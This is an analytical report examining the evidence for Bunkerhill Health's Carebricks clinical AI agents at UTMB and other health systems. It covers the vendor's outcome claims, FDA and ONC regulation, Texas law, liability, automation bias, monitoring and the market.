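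The UCSF proposal, by contrast, gives an accuracy figure and lists the risks. The tool picked the right specialist about 90% of the time when checked against physicians' assessments and confirmed diagnoses, compared with about 60% for a call centre at Johns Hopkins. One member of the proposal's team runs the company that makes the tool, so these figures aren't independent either. Even so, they suggest that a hospital can expect about one referral in ten to go to the wrong specialist. The team designed the tool to err towards treating patients as urgent, since seeing someone too early does less harm than delaying a cancer patient.

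UTMB hasn't published how often its agent ranks an urgent kidney patient as routine. This error matters most, and shorter average waits could hide it. If the agent sent a patient with rapidly failing kidneys to a video appointment, the average would include a short wait for that patient.

Hospitals can measure waits properly without running a large trial. Poyah and Quraishi (2020), in *The Impact of a New Triage and Booking System*, studied a kidney clinic in Halifax, Canada, that in 2014 introduced standard referral forms, new triage rules and protected appointments for urgent patients. They tracked the number of referrals and the wait in each urgency category before and after the change, so readers can see whether urgent patients were the ones who benefited. The clinic used no AI, and it also added appointments for new patients, so its results can't be credited to triage alone.

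### Faster follow-up of lung nodules

In July 2026, Bunkerhill Health claimed that UTMB deals with urgent lung nodule cases 80% faster and that twice as many patients get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. The company had already given the 80% figure in January, so in July it was more likely repeating an early measurement than reporting a new one with the same result.

By "80% faster", the company probably meant that a task that took ten days now takes two, and most people would understand it that way. Taken literally, it means the work goes at 1.8 times the old speed, so ten days become about five and a half.

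Which stretch of time the company measured matters more. According to the January release, UTMB now "navigates" urgent cases faster, and according to the July release, it "addresses" them faster. Either verb could refer to the time until a coordinator reads the report, until the patient sees a specialist, or until a biopsy. Suppose a coordinator used to read the report on day 10, and the patient had a biopsy on day 45. If the agent lets the coordinator read it on day 2 and the later steps take as long as before, the first step is 80% faster, but the biopsy comes on day 37, only 18% sooner. Those eight days could still matter to someone with a fast-growing cancer.

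Doubling follow-up may be the most valuable result, because cancers can grow undetected in patients who never return for a scan. But Bunkerhill did not give the follow-up rate before or after the change. A rise from 20% to 40% would still leave most patients without proper follow-up, while a rise from 45% to 90% would nearly solve the problem.

The timing also makes it unclear what the figure counts. Under the Fleischner guideline, a patient whose 7 mm nodule was found in January 2026 should have a scan between July 2026 and January 2027. The company announced the result in mid-July, when hardly any patients with nodules of that size found in 2026 could have had that scan. The figure may therefore include scans that doctors had only ordered, or it may come mainly from nodules found in 2025 and larger ones that need a scan sooner. Ordering a scan is progress, but some patients won't turn up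 for it.

Other hospitals have described their nodule software in more detail. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules* (2025) covers every outpatient and emergency CT scan at one hospital from 20 February to 20 March 2024. A language program searched the radiologists' reports, and a nodule expert reviewed every report it flagged. This design can't find nodules the program missed, but it establishes which scans were included and who decided whether a flag was right. *Maximizing high-risk incidental pulmonary nodule referrals using artificial intelligence* compares referral rates at JPS in Fort Worth before and after the hospital introduced its software. UTMB could do either kind of study with records it already has.

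The July release also mentions a "drastic reduction" in coordinators' manual work. This is very plausible, since reading reports to find nodules is slow and software is good at it. Coordinator hours per patient would show how large the saving is and whether coordinators now spend the time calling patients.

### Hundreds of thousands of dollars from billing codes

The fourth result is financial. After a hospital stay, staff turn the doctors' notes into billing codes, and insurers generally pay more for sicker patients. If a doctor treats a patient's kidney failure but barely mentions it in the notes, insurers may pay the hospital too little. Bunkerhill Health said in January 2026 that UTMB had used a documentation agent to align its billing codes with the care it delivered, and that this captured "hundreds of thousands of dollars of revenue in the first month".

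The figure may well be accurate, since a hospital can measure money more easily than saved lives. But "captured" could mean that UTMB sent out larger bills, some of which insurers might later refuse to pay. The first month may also have included a backlog of old cases. If so, multiplying that month's gain by twelve would greatly overstate the gain for a year.

The release doesn't give the number of codes the agent raised or the number it lowered. Notes and codes contain mistakes in both directions, so an accurate agent should sometimes find that a hospital has charged too much. If nearly every change raises the bill, either UTMB had been consistently undercharging or the agent looks only for undercharging. Independent coders could check a random sample of changed and unchanged cases without knowing which were which. The extra money comes from insurers and public programmes such as Medicare,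 so it is a gain for UTMB but not a saving for the healthcare system as a whole.

Hospitals probably buy the platform more for this agent than for any of the others. If Medicare paid $15.50 for each of UTMB's 450 calcium scans a month, the hospital would collect about $7,000. The billing agent brought in "hundreds of thousands" of dollars in its first month, which is at least 28 times as much if the phrase means $200,000 or more. A hospital could use such gains to fund its calcium programme, which would be good for patients, but it could also decide to add only billing agents from then on.

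### What UTMB and KLAS add

UTMB executive McCaffrey says in the July release that the hospital has "already seen tremendous impact on patient care", and he told Fierce Healthcare that calcium detection has "definitely saved the lives of patients". These statements are more credible than a company's advertising because he risks some of his own reputation by making them. But he chose and promotes the technology, so he isn't an independent judge of it.

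UTMB's article about its triage tools names Epic but doesn't mention Bunkerhill. It credits a team in the hospital's IT department that develops tools with startups, other departments and established suppliers. The team tries out ideas in a test system separate from the live health record, then rebuilds and validates the ones worth keeping before they reach patients. This caution is reassuring, but it requires a good deal of staff work that a smaller hospital buying Carebricks might not be able to do.

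UTMB also uses other companies' AI. Anthropic's *Qualified Health and the University of Texas System use Claude* says that protocols built on its Claude models are screening more than a million UTMB patients for people who need treatment. This sounds similar to what some Carebricks agents do. If UTMB reported next year that more patients were getting heart or lung treatment, it would have to separate the effects of at least two systems.

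The Next Web pointed out in July that the company supplied the figures, that they came from one institution and that nobody had audited them. The nearest thing to an outside check is a case study that Smith and Partridge published in March 2026 for KLAS, which collects hospitals' opinions of the software they use. It describes how UTMB's leaders use Carebricks to work more efficiently and to help with following up incidental findings, prioritizing referrals, and interpreting laboratory and imaging results.

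It can therefore show whether a customer is satisfied, which is useful to other hospitals considering the product. KLAS calls it "an initial look" and warns that scores can change significantly as it interviews more customers, especially when a product has few. The customer here is also the one Bunkerhill features in its press releases, and an unhappy customer elsewhere would not appear in the study. Leaders' satisfaction is good evidence that the agents save work, but leaders can't know how many nodules or urgent referrals the agents missed unless someone has checked.

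### The other health systems

Garfinkle names seven of the 15 health systems using Carebricks: UTMB, Cleveland Clinic, Mayo Clinic, Intermountain Health, Ballad Health, Sentara Health and Endeavor Health. In December 2025 Bunkerhill Health said the platform was live at UTMB, Cleveland Clinic, Mayo Clinic and "dozens of other hospitals". The two counts are compatible because Garfinkle counts health systems, while the company was counting hospitals.

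Of the health systems other than UTMB, McLaren Health Care in Michigan has described its use most clearly. It launched a heart screening programme with Bunkerhill that looks for calcium in the coronary arteries and on the aortic valve in chest CTs ordered for other reasons. HIT Consultant reports that McLaren was the first health system in Michigan, and one of five in the country, to use AI to find aortic valve calcium on routine scans. With so few others using it, McLaren could learn little from them about how many patients to expect or how many would need treatment. McLaren hasn't published its results.

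Much less is known about the more famous customers. Intermountain, Cleveland Clinic and Mayo Clinic have not published how many agents they run, how many patients are affected or what the agents have achieved. Intermountain's cardiologists know the limits of calcium scoring better than most, because its researchers ran the CorCal trial. Mayo Clinic's status as a customer shows that the product passed a demanding buyer's review, but Mayo may not use it widely, since a customer could be running one small agent in one department.

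Most of these customers are also new. Khandwala said in July 2026 that the company had signed more than a dozen health systems in the past year, according to The Next Web. If 15 were using the platform by then, very few can have been customers for much longer than a year. Most had not had time to see whether patients came back for a follow-up scan, let alone whether they had fewer heart attacks, so their lack of reported results is not evidence that the agents failed. By mid-2027, though, several should have a full year of records, and it will be harder to excuse having results only from UTMB.

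### What stronger evidence looks like

Researchers can learn much more about medical AI when they plan to study it, as they did in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers et al. (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, without raising more false alarms.

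The researchers could calculate these percentages because they also counted the cancers that screening missed, which doctors diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram had seemed clear. UTMB has published no count of the patients its agents missed. The researchers assigned the two groups at random, so new staff or a change in the kind of patients couldn't explain the difference, as they might at UTMB's kidney clinic.

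In this trial, cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. If 106,000 women weren't enough to settle the point, a few months of patients at one Texas hospital can't show that an agent prevents deaths. The trial also tested one well-defined task, and no hospital could run a study of that size for each of 22 agents. An agent that fills in insurance forms wouldn't need one, because staff can count the refusals.

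For agents that decide which patients get attention first, UTMB could run a much cheaper test. It can't start a new triage agent in every specialty on the same day, so it could draw lots to decide which clinics go first and use the others as a fair comparison group until their turn comes. It would then need only to record how long urgent patients waited in each clinic and have specialists review a sample of the referrals the agent had ranked as routine.

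## 2025 to 2026: the rules for hospital agents and who answers for their errors

No law requires UTMB to run such a test. The FDA asks for evidence only when software counts as a medical device, and some of UTMB's agents probably don't. The hospital largely decides how much checking those agents need.

### Which agents are medical devices

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the agency explains how it reads that law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*. Software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

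- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
- It gives a health professional support or recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets that professional check the reasons for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

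The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. Software no longer fails the test for exemption from device regulation just because it supports time-critical decisions, according to the National Law Review. The FDA used to expect software to offer several options. Now it won't enforce its device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

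Under the lung nodule guideline, for example, a higher-risk patient with a 7 mm nodule has only one next step, a CT, so an agent could recommend just that and still get the lenient treatment. For a nodule over 8 mm, the guideline gives several options, so an agent that recommended only a biopsy would not get it.

Software that scores calcium is a device because it analyzes a medical image, and the exemption excludes software that does this, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The rest of a calcium agent, which sorts patients by fixed rules once it has the score, is harder to classify. The CITI Program, which trains researchers and clinicians, says that software that matches patient records to guidelines usually qualifies for the exemption. But the exemption covers recommendations to health professionals, so an agent that wrote to patients on its own would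 need some other legal basis.

It is unclear whether an agent that ranks kidney referrals counts as a device. It presumably reads notes and laboratory values, not images. Prioritized lists of treatments or tests usually qualify for exemption, according to the CITI Program, but a queue of patients is not a list of options for one patient. In the FDA's heart disease examples, software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established data can be exempt, while software that predicts an imminent event is a device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. By analogy, an agent that sorted referrals by the published stages of kidney disease would probably be exempt, but one that predicted who would need dialysis within weeks probably would not.

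It also matters when a professional reviews the agent's ranking. A specialist who sees the laboratory values behind each ranking can "independently review the basis" for it, a phrase from the law quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. If the agent moves patients to video appointments before any professional has looked, it is directing care instead of supporting it. The Cures Act separately exempts administrative software, including software for appointments, but a company's argument that the agent only manages a schedule is weak when the severity of a disease decides the order.

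An agent that prepares prior authorization requests is the clearest case of one that is almost certainly not a device, because collecting notes and filling in an insurer's form is administrative work. It would be closer to one if it also recommended which treatment to request. Someone should still check the form, because a symptom the software made up would become a false statement to the insurer.

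If an agent is classified as a medical device, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the agent may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Exempt agents have no equivalent reporting system, so one hospital might never learn of an error that another had already found. Hospitals also build agents on Carebricks with their own instructions. If one of those agents turned out to be a device, it is unclear whether the FDA would treat Bunkerhill or the hospital as the manufacturer.

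### When a referral respects the label

Bunkerhill sells agents that take action, but under the label for its calcium algorithms, the score is information for a physician, who must review the patient's results before anything further happens. Only some ways of using the agents with these algorithms are compatible with that label.

| What happens after the software scores the scan | Does it fit the label? |
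|---|---|
| The agent drafts a cardiology referral, and a physician reviews the results and signs it | Yes |
| The agent sends the score to the patient's doctor, who decides what to do | Yes |
| A nurse confirms the score, and the agent then writes to the patient | Unclear, because the label requires a physician |
| A physician approves a rule in advance that refers everyone who scores 300 or more | Probably not, because no physician has reviewed that patient's results |
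| The agent books the appointment on the score alone | No |

UTMB may be in the unclear row, because VentureBeat's account doesn't specify that the person who confirms each score there is a physician.

A referral can do harm, although the cardiologist's review at the appointment reduces the risk. Reading the label strictly takes up physicians' time, but iCAC put about one scan in five in the wrong group in its FDA test. Each false alarm that reaches a patient causes worry and uses an appointment that someone else needed.

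Doctors may lawfully use a cleared device in ways its label doesn't describe, so a hospital that did so would not automatically break FDA rules. Bunkerhill has less freedom, because the FDA can judge a device's intended use partly from how the company sells it, and a major change in that use requires a new clearance. The FDA cleared iCAC under its regulation for CT systems. The agency has a separate category for radiology software that flags urgent cases, and Bunkerhill could need a clearance in that category if it promoted iCAC as a way to decide who gets seen first.

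### Less information from developers

Most of the other federal rules on hospital AI come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software. In October 2026 ONC finalized HTI-5, a rule that removes 14 of the programme's 60 requirements and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

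Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HTI-5 abolishes the "model card" for AI tools, along with the developer's duty to manage their risks. From January 2025, the card required developers of certified record software to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool they offered, such as one that warns of sepsis. These included who had paid for the tool, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

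ONC had originally proposed removing 34 requirements, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026), which compared the model card to a nutrition label. ONC gave up many of those cuts but kept the one to the model card requirement. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the paperwork discouraged investment. Most commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards mainly helped the hospital committees that choose and check software. They were right, because the executive who approves an agent should read about its training data even if a doctor on a night shift has no time to.

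The direct effect on Bunkerhill is probably small. The old rule covered tools that developers of certified record software, such as Epic, supplied with their products, while Carebricks connects to the record from outside. The rule also had a gap for agents: for decision support that doesn't use a trained model, it excluded software that "initiates an action without a user's knowledge", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A hospital that wants the 31 facts about a Carebricks agent has to require them in its contract, and probably always had to.

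HTI-5's plans for future certification may matter more to agents. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC plans to focus certification on standard connections between programs, including ones that "move beyond read-only interactions". An agent could then place orders in many hospitals' records without custom work for each one. The government is making it easier for software to act in patients' records while requiring developers to disclose less about how their tools work.

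### Discrimination and Texas law

Nonalgorithmic calls the federal nondiscrimination rule the only federal minimum standard left for many tools outside the FDA's reach. The rule, which implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

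A kidney agent almost certainly falls under this duty, because laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test and the patient's age and sex. But a program can be biased without using race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program chose too few Black patients. Correcting this would have raised their share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that searched only for programs with race as an input would have missed this one, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

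Texas added three laws in 2025 that matter for hospital agents:

- Senate Bill 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates, and they must tell patients that they use it.
- House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to tell patients about AI used in their care by the time the care begins, except in an emergency.
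- Senate Bill 815 bars the companies that review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse one.

Under House Bill 149, a letter sent after the scan, like the one David Hirsch received, may come too late, so UTMB would be safer telling patients at check-in. Senate Bill 1188 applies more clearly to a calcium referral than to a kidney queue, since deciding who goes first is arguably neither a diagnosis nor a treatment recommendation. Senate Bill 815 lets hospitals use agents to write the requests.

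### Who pays when a patient waits too long

If the agent ranks a woman with rapidly failing kidneys as routine, she might wait 77 days for a specialist and end up on dialysis. The Next Web called accountability for such a mistake a question "every deployment has to answer". American courts have had little chance to address it, so Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) draws mostly on lawsuits over older kinds of software.

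To win a negligence case against a clinician, she would have to prove that the clinician was careless and that this caused the harm. The kidney specialist may never have seen her referral. Her family doctor is more exposed to a claim if her test results were alarming and nobody followed up on the appointment. A specialist who saw those results and left her in the routine queue would be the easiest to blame.

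The hospital chose the agent, set its instructions and decided how closely to check it. If the hospital is private, she could argue that it should have tested the agent on real referrals or reviewed a sample of its rankings. The agent's log would be important evidence for both sides.

UTMB is a state institution, which makes her case much harder. Texas limits claims against state bodies to $250,000 per person, and generally allows them only when the injury came from a vehicle or from the condition or use of physical property. In *University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston v. York* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court held that information in medical records is not physical property. UTMB could argue that a position in a queue is also information. State law would mostly protect its doctors because they are state employees. She would also have to show that earlier care would more likely than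 not have prevented the harm. Texas does not compensate patients for losing a smaller chance, so if prompt treatment saves the kidneys of 40% of such patients, she would probably receive nothing.

That leaves Bunkerhill, and FDA clearance wouldn't protect it much, even if the agent contained a cleared algorithm. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed injured patients to bring state-law claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, partly because that review focuses on equivalence more than safety. But courts disagree on whether software is a "product" under product liability law, and Bunkerhill could argue that the hospital wrote the instructions. Their contract may also decide which of them pays, but Bunkerhill hasn't published its terms. At UTMB, the people best able to prevent the error would probably be the least likely to have to pay for it.

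### Reviewers who trust the software too much

The FDA's test and the calcium label both rely on a professional to catch the software's mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well that works in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

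Giving reasons may not solve this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations did not significantly help. Those explanations were coloured areas on an X-ray. A radiologist's sentence giving a nodule's size is much easier to check, so a well-designed agent could do better.

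Reviewers do sometimes overrule the AI. Medicare's WISeR pilot is testing AI for prior authorization in six states, including Texas. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of the Texas requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). They knew that the software had not approved these requests and that they had to decide. A nurse who spends all afternoon confirming calcium scores, nearly all of them correct, has less reason to stay alert.

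### Software that gets worse

A tool can also perform worse in a hospital than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis alert at the University of Michigan. The alert scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays in which a patient had sepsis.

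Performance can change even if nobody touches the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off the same alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the pandemic. Some of those patients were sicker, so the increase doesn't measure lost accuracy, but staff had more than twice as many alerts per patient to deal with. A new scanner or a new template for radiology reports could have a similar effect on an agent.

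### The Mayo Clinic lawsuit

Hospitals also have to be willing to act on bad results. In July 2026 a former research director at Mayo Clinic, a Bunkerhill customer, sued the clinic in federal court in Minnesota. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) summarizes her complaint, which alleges that her supervisor and a senior member of Mayo's research review board pushed to skip or rush ethical review of several projects. It also alleges that one team deleted unfavourable results to hide a 67% error rate, and that ten other whistleblower reports raised similar concerns about that project. When she pressed a senior leader, he allegedly told her that fixing the problem would use up "political capital".

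She says that Mayo then disciplined her and dismissed her in December 2025. According to MPR News' *Mayo Clinic*, her broader claim is that a rush to use AI put patient care and privacy at risk. Romero's account includes no reply from Mayo to the lawsuit, though the plaintiff's own complaint states that Mayo's HR department had found her discipline consistent with company policy. No court had ruled on any of her claims when Romero wrote.

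Neither account connects the case to Bunkerhill. The Next Web mentioned the lawsuit in an article about the company's funding, but only as an example of the risks in the field. The allegations concern research projects, not Carebricks agents in daily use.

### What a hospital would have to monitor

The first thing to measure is missed cases. Specialists could reread a sample of the referrals the kidney agent marked routine. The hospital could also identify patients who started dialysis or came to the emergency department while waiting, and check what priority the agent had given them. This second check finds serious mistakes faster than random sampling, but it misses patients who were harmed and didn't come back.

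Override counts are hard to interpret. If reviewers changed none of the agent's last 500 decisions, either the agent was excellent or nobody was checking. The hospital could find out by giving reviewers a few old cases with known errors, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone's care. It should also record how long each review takes, since a physician who approves 60 referrals in five minutes has not read them.

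A good overall result can hide a bad one for a smaller group of patients. Suppose specialists identify 120 urgent referrals, and the agent ranked 107 of them (89%) as urgent. It caught 92 of the 100 for patients who speak English, but only 15 of the 20 (75%) for patients who speak only Spanish. With only 20 patients in the second group, the gap could be chance, so the hospital should read the five missed referrals immediately and keep tracking the results for both groups. It should also compare patients who were equally sick, because the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looked fair until they made that comparison.

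The hospital also has to test the agent again whenever someone changes the language model, the instructions or the format of the data. It could keep 1,000 old referrals with rankings agreed by specialists and run the old and new versions on them. Both versions might get 950 right even if the new one fixed 20 errors and introduced 20 others. The update would be dangerous if the new errors were all urgent patients ranked as routine.

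All this takes staff time, even after the agent goes live. Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer reported that the costs of maintaining clinical AI are "far higher" than expected, according to *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026). A hospital with 22 agents can't monitor them all equally closely, so it should focus on those that decide who gets care first. Its contract should also require Bunkerhill to give notice before changing a model, so that the hospital can test the update.

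## July to December 2026: the investors' case and the competition

Hospitals are slow to adopt AI partly because agents need staff time after they go live. Bunkerhill's investors believe this slow adoption has held the field back more than any weakness in the software. In Bunkerhill's July release, Vinod Khosla says the bottleneck "was never the technology" and that the hard part was getting a health system to run it. Lin draws the same lesson from the Stanford algorithm, which was good enough to publish but then sat unused. The investors are betting that once a company has learned how to get AI into hospitals, it can sell them almost any kind of agent.

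### Whether adoption is the bottleneck

Surveys partly support the investors' case. Qventus, which sells AI for running hospitals, surveyed more than 60 technology leaders at health systems. It found that 42% of health systems were deploying AI for several purposes but only 4% had scaled it up with measurable results, according to HIT Consultant. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) similarly reports, based on more than two dozen leaders, that their organisations had adopted AI widely but had large gaps in how they tested it and measured its success.

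Some AI has spread quickly, though. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals using Epic had adopted ambient AI, which listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. A draft note saves the doctor work the same day, while calcium software adds work by finding extra patients to treat. So adoption probably depends a good deal on whether a product reduces or adds to staff's work. That would help explain why Bunkerhill moved on to agents that write the letters and fill in the forms.

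"Never" is also too strong, because Carebricks could hardly exist without large language models, and hospitals still have little evidence of how reliably agents work with real patient records.

Khosla also told Garfinkle that software "used to be a pain for hospitals" but that every hospital system is now trying to adopt AI. If he is right, adoption is getting easier for Bunkerhill's competitors too, and the company's skill at getting into hospitals is less of an advantage than it was.

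Lin told Garfinkle that he is drawn to industries with "regulatory capture", in which the rules come to protect established companies. He compared healthcare to the markets that Airbnb, Uber and DoorDash entered. The comparison is weak because those companies could sign up consumers directly, often before regulators had decided how to treat them. Bunkerhill has to persuade the established institutions, and its algorithms need FDA clearance before it can sell them. Its nine clearances give it some protection, since a competitor would need time and a lot of scans to get its own.

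### One platform or a hundred vendors

Khandwala asks why a hospital should need "100 different companies to solve 100 different problems". Hospitals do seem tired of small suppliers. In *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster*, an article from HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers, the head of a billing company blames the vendor cuts largely on poor returns. Pennic (2026) reports in *Rock Health Q3 2026 Market Update* that buyers have moved from trying out single tools to consolidating.

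But Bunkerhill's competitors also pitch a single platform. In Qualified Health's *The Next Chapter of Healthcare and the Work Ahead*, a co-founder of the company describes health systems as "exhausted" after investing in dozens of single-purpose tools. Pennic (2026), in *Prosper AI Raises $30M to Scale Patient Access Automation*, reports that a founder of Prosper AI says healthcare providers want a single platform.

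UTMB uses both Bunkerhill's Carebricks and Qualified Health's platform, which each let hospitals build and run their own agents. According to Anthropic, cardiologists at UTMB's heart institute log into Qualified Health's platform to see patients whose treatment for heart failure or valve disease could be improved. Bunkerhill sells algorithms that look for valve disease, so the two suppliers are working on closely related problems for the same hospital.

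Peter McCaffrey, the UTMB executive who praises Bunkerhill in its press release, praises its competitor Qualified Health just as warmly. Fierce Healthcare's *Qualified Health locks in $125M in fresh funding to scale enterprise AI* quotes him calling the company "an exceptional partner" whose returns have "already exceeded expectations". UTMB may have good reasons to keep two suppliers, such as comparing them or bargaining over price. But if Bunkerhill's showcase customer hasn't settled on one platform, other customers may not either.

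Qualified Health says it generated more than $15 million in "run-rate impact" at UTMB within six months. A run rate projects a recent pace over a full year, so UTMB had not necessarily gained $15 million by then. "Impact" could also combine new income, lower costs and an estimated value for staff time. The figure is larger than any financial result Bunkerhill has published for its own work at UTMB, but Qualified Health explains it no better than Bunkerhill explains its results.

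### Hospitals that choose Epic first

Epic is the supplier with the most to gain from consolidation because its software already holds the patient records. Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026) surveyed 112 executives at health systems that use Epic. It found that 71% put Epic's products first whenever possible, and the other 29% compared Epic and outside suppliers on equal terms. Epic received nearly 60% of these systems' spending on clinical and administrative software.

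Among the respondents, 91% also had complete or significant confidence that Epic's AI would match the best outside products. About half said an outside supplier had to show a "significantly higher" return than Epic to win a contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *57% of health systems rank AI as top tech priority* reports that 41% of executives in another survey expected smaller capital budgets over the next two years.

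Startups can still sell directly to some hospital departments. In Redesign Health's survey, 52% of executives said department heads could make purchasing decisions on their own, and 43% said AI tools usually start in a department's budget before moving to central IT. A radiology department could buy a calcium algorithm this way, although a central committee would probably still review it. Carebricks is harder to sell to one department because the argument for it is that the whole hospital should share it. The more Bunkerhill sells itself as a platform, the sooner it has to persuade the central IT staff who also manage Epic.

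Bunkerhill is also expanding from an area where executives think startups can compete into others where they are less sure. When asked to pick the four areas where a new startup had the best chance, 44% of executives chose imaging AI, 24% chose billing and payment AI, and 16% chose population health, which includes finding groups of patients who need care. They gave outside suppliers some of the lowest scores in clinical decision support, but the best and worst of the 17 areas differed by only 0.36 points on a five-point scale, so these scores shouldn't be given too much weight.

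The sample is also a poor match for Bunkerhill's customers. Just over half the respondents worked at for-profit systems, although most American hospitals are nonprofit, and only 8%, or about nine people, worked at systems affiliated with academic medical centres. UTMB, Mayo Clinic and Cleveland Clinic are academic institutions, with more specialists and experience of testing new software than most community hospitals. Redesign Health builds and funds healthcare startups, so it has an interest in finding openings for them.

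In MedCity News' *Epic-First Doesn't Mean Epic-Only* (2026), a startup's track record seemed to matter little to the executives surveyed. Nearly two-thirds said they would be likely to buy from a company with three or fewer live customers, compared with 76% for an established supplier. Expressing interest in a survey is easier than signing a contract, but if the executives meant what they said, Bunkerhill's famous customers give it less of an advantage over a brand-new competitor than its investors suppose.

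Epic's strength in AI agents is convenience, because its customers already have the contract, the data connections and staff who know the software. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) notes that Epic is giving them more ways to build their own agents. UTMB, a Bunkerhill customer, used standard Epic tools for its e-consult system, so it can do part of the work of sorting referrals without Carebricks.

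Bunkerhill's algorithms for measuring calcium have regulatory clearance, and its employees will build an agent with a hospital's staff. It can also offer an agent before Epic does. In a Qventus survey, 74% of leaders saw reliance on their record supplier as an obstacle to their AI plans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress*. This may be consistent with the confidence reported in Redesign Health's survey, because a hospital can expect Epic to produce a good agent eventually and still not want to wait for it. But Bunkerhill would have to keep finding new uses for its agents as Epic caught up with the old ones.

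### Revenue of $4 million or $10 million

The Next Web reported in July that Khandwala said revenue had grown 20-fold over the past year. Standout, the recruiting site, gives a rise from $200,000 to $10 million, which is 50-fold. Khandwala's claim is stronger because it comes from a named chief executive, while Standout doesn't say where its figures come from and lists the wrong funding stage on the same page. But Standout is the only source that gives dollar amounts, and a multiple alone can't show how large the company is.

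The table shows what each claim would mean for the average customer, assuming all 15 health systems were paying by the end of the year.

| Assumption | Revenue a year earlier | Latest revenue | Average per health system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold growth from Standout's starting figure | $200,000 | $4 million | $267,000 |
| 20-fold growth to Standout's final figure | $500,000 | $10 million | $667,000 |
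| Standout's figures as given | $200,000 | $10 million | $667,000 |

Both claims could be roughly right if they cover different 12-month periods, or if one counts money earned and the other counts signed contracts. A company can also multiply its latest month's revenue by twelve and call the result annual revenue. For a fast-growing business, that figure is higher than the revenue in its accounts for the year. Bunkerhill hasn't published its accounts, so $4 million to $10 million is best treated as a plausible range.

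Twenty-fold growth is less remarkable from such a small base. Since Bunkerhill signed more than a dozen health systems that year, it probably had no more than two of its 15 at the start. Going from two customers to 15 would multiply revenue by 7.5 if the average payment stayed the same. To reach 20-fold growth, the average payment would also have had to rise about 2.7-fold, and to reach 50-fold, about 6.7-fold. Either is possible, since a hospital might start with one agent and add others, but 50-fold growth would require customers to expand their use very quickly.

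A few large contracts may also be raising the average. If UTMB, with its 22 agents, paid $2 million of a $10 million total, the other 14 systems would average about $571,000. Losing UTMB would then cost the company a fifth of its revenue.

Medicare's payment for calcium scoring can't explain contracts of this size. At $15.50 a scan, a hospital would need Medicare to pay for about 43,000 scans a year to cover a $667,000 contract, or about 17,000 to cover one of $267,000. Health systems paying this much must expect most of the benefit to come from other agents or from the care that follows a scan.

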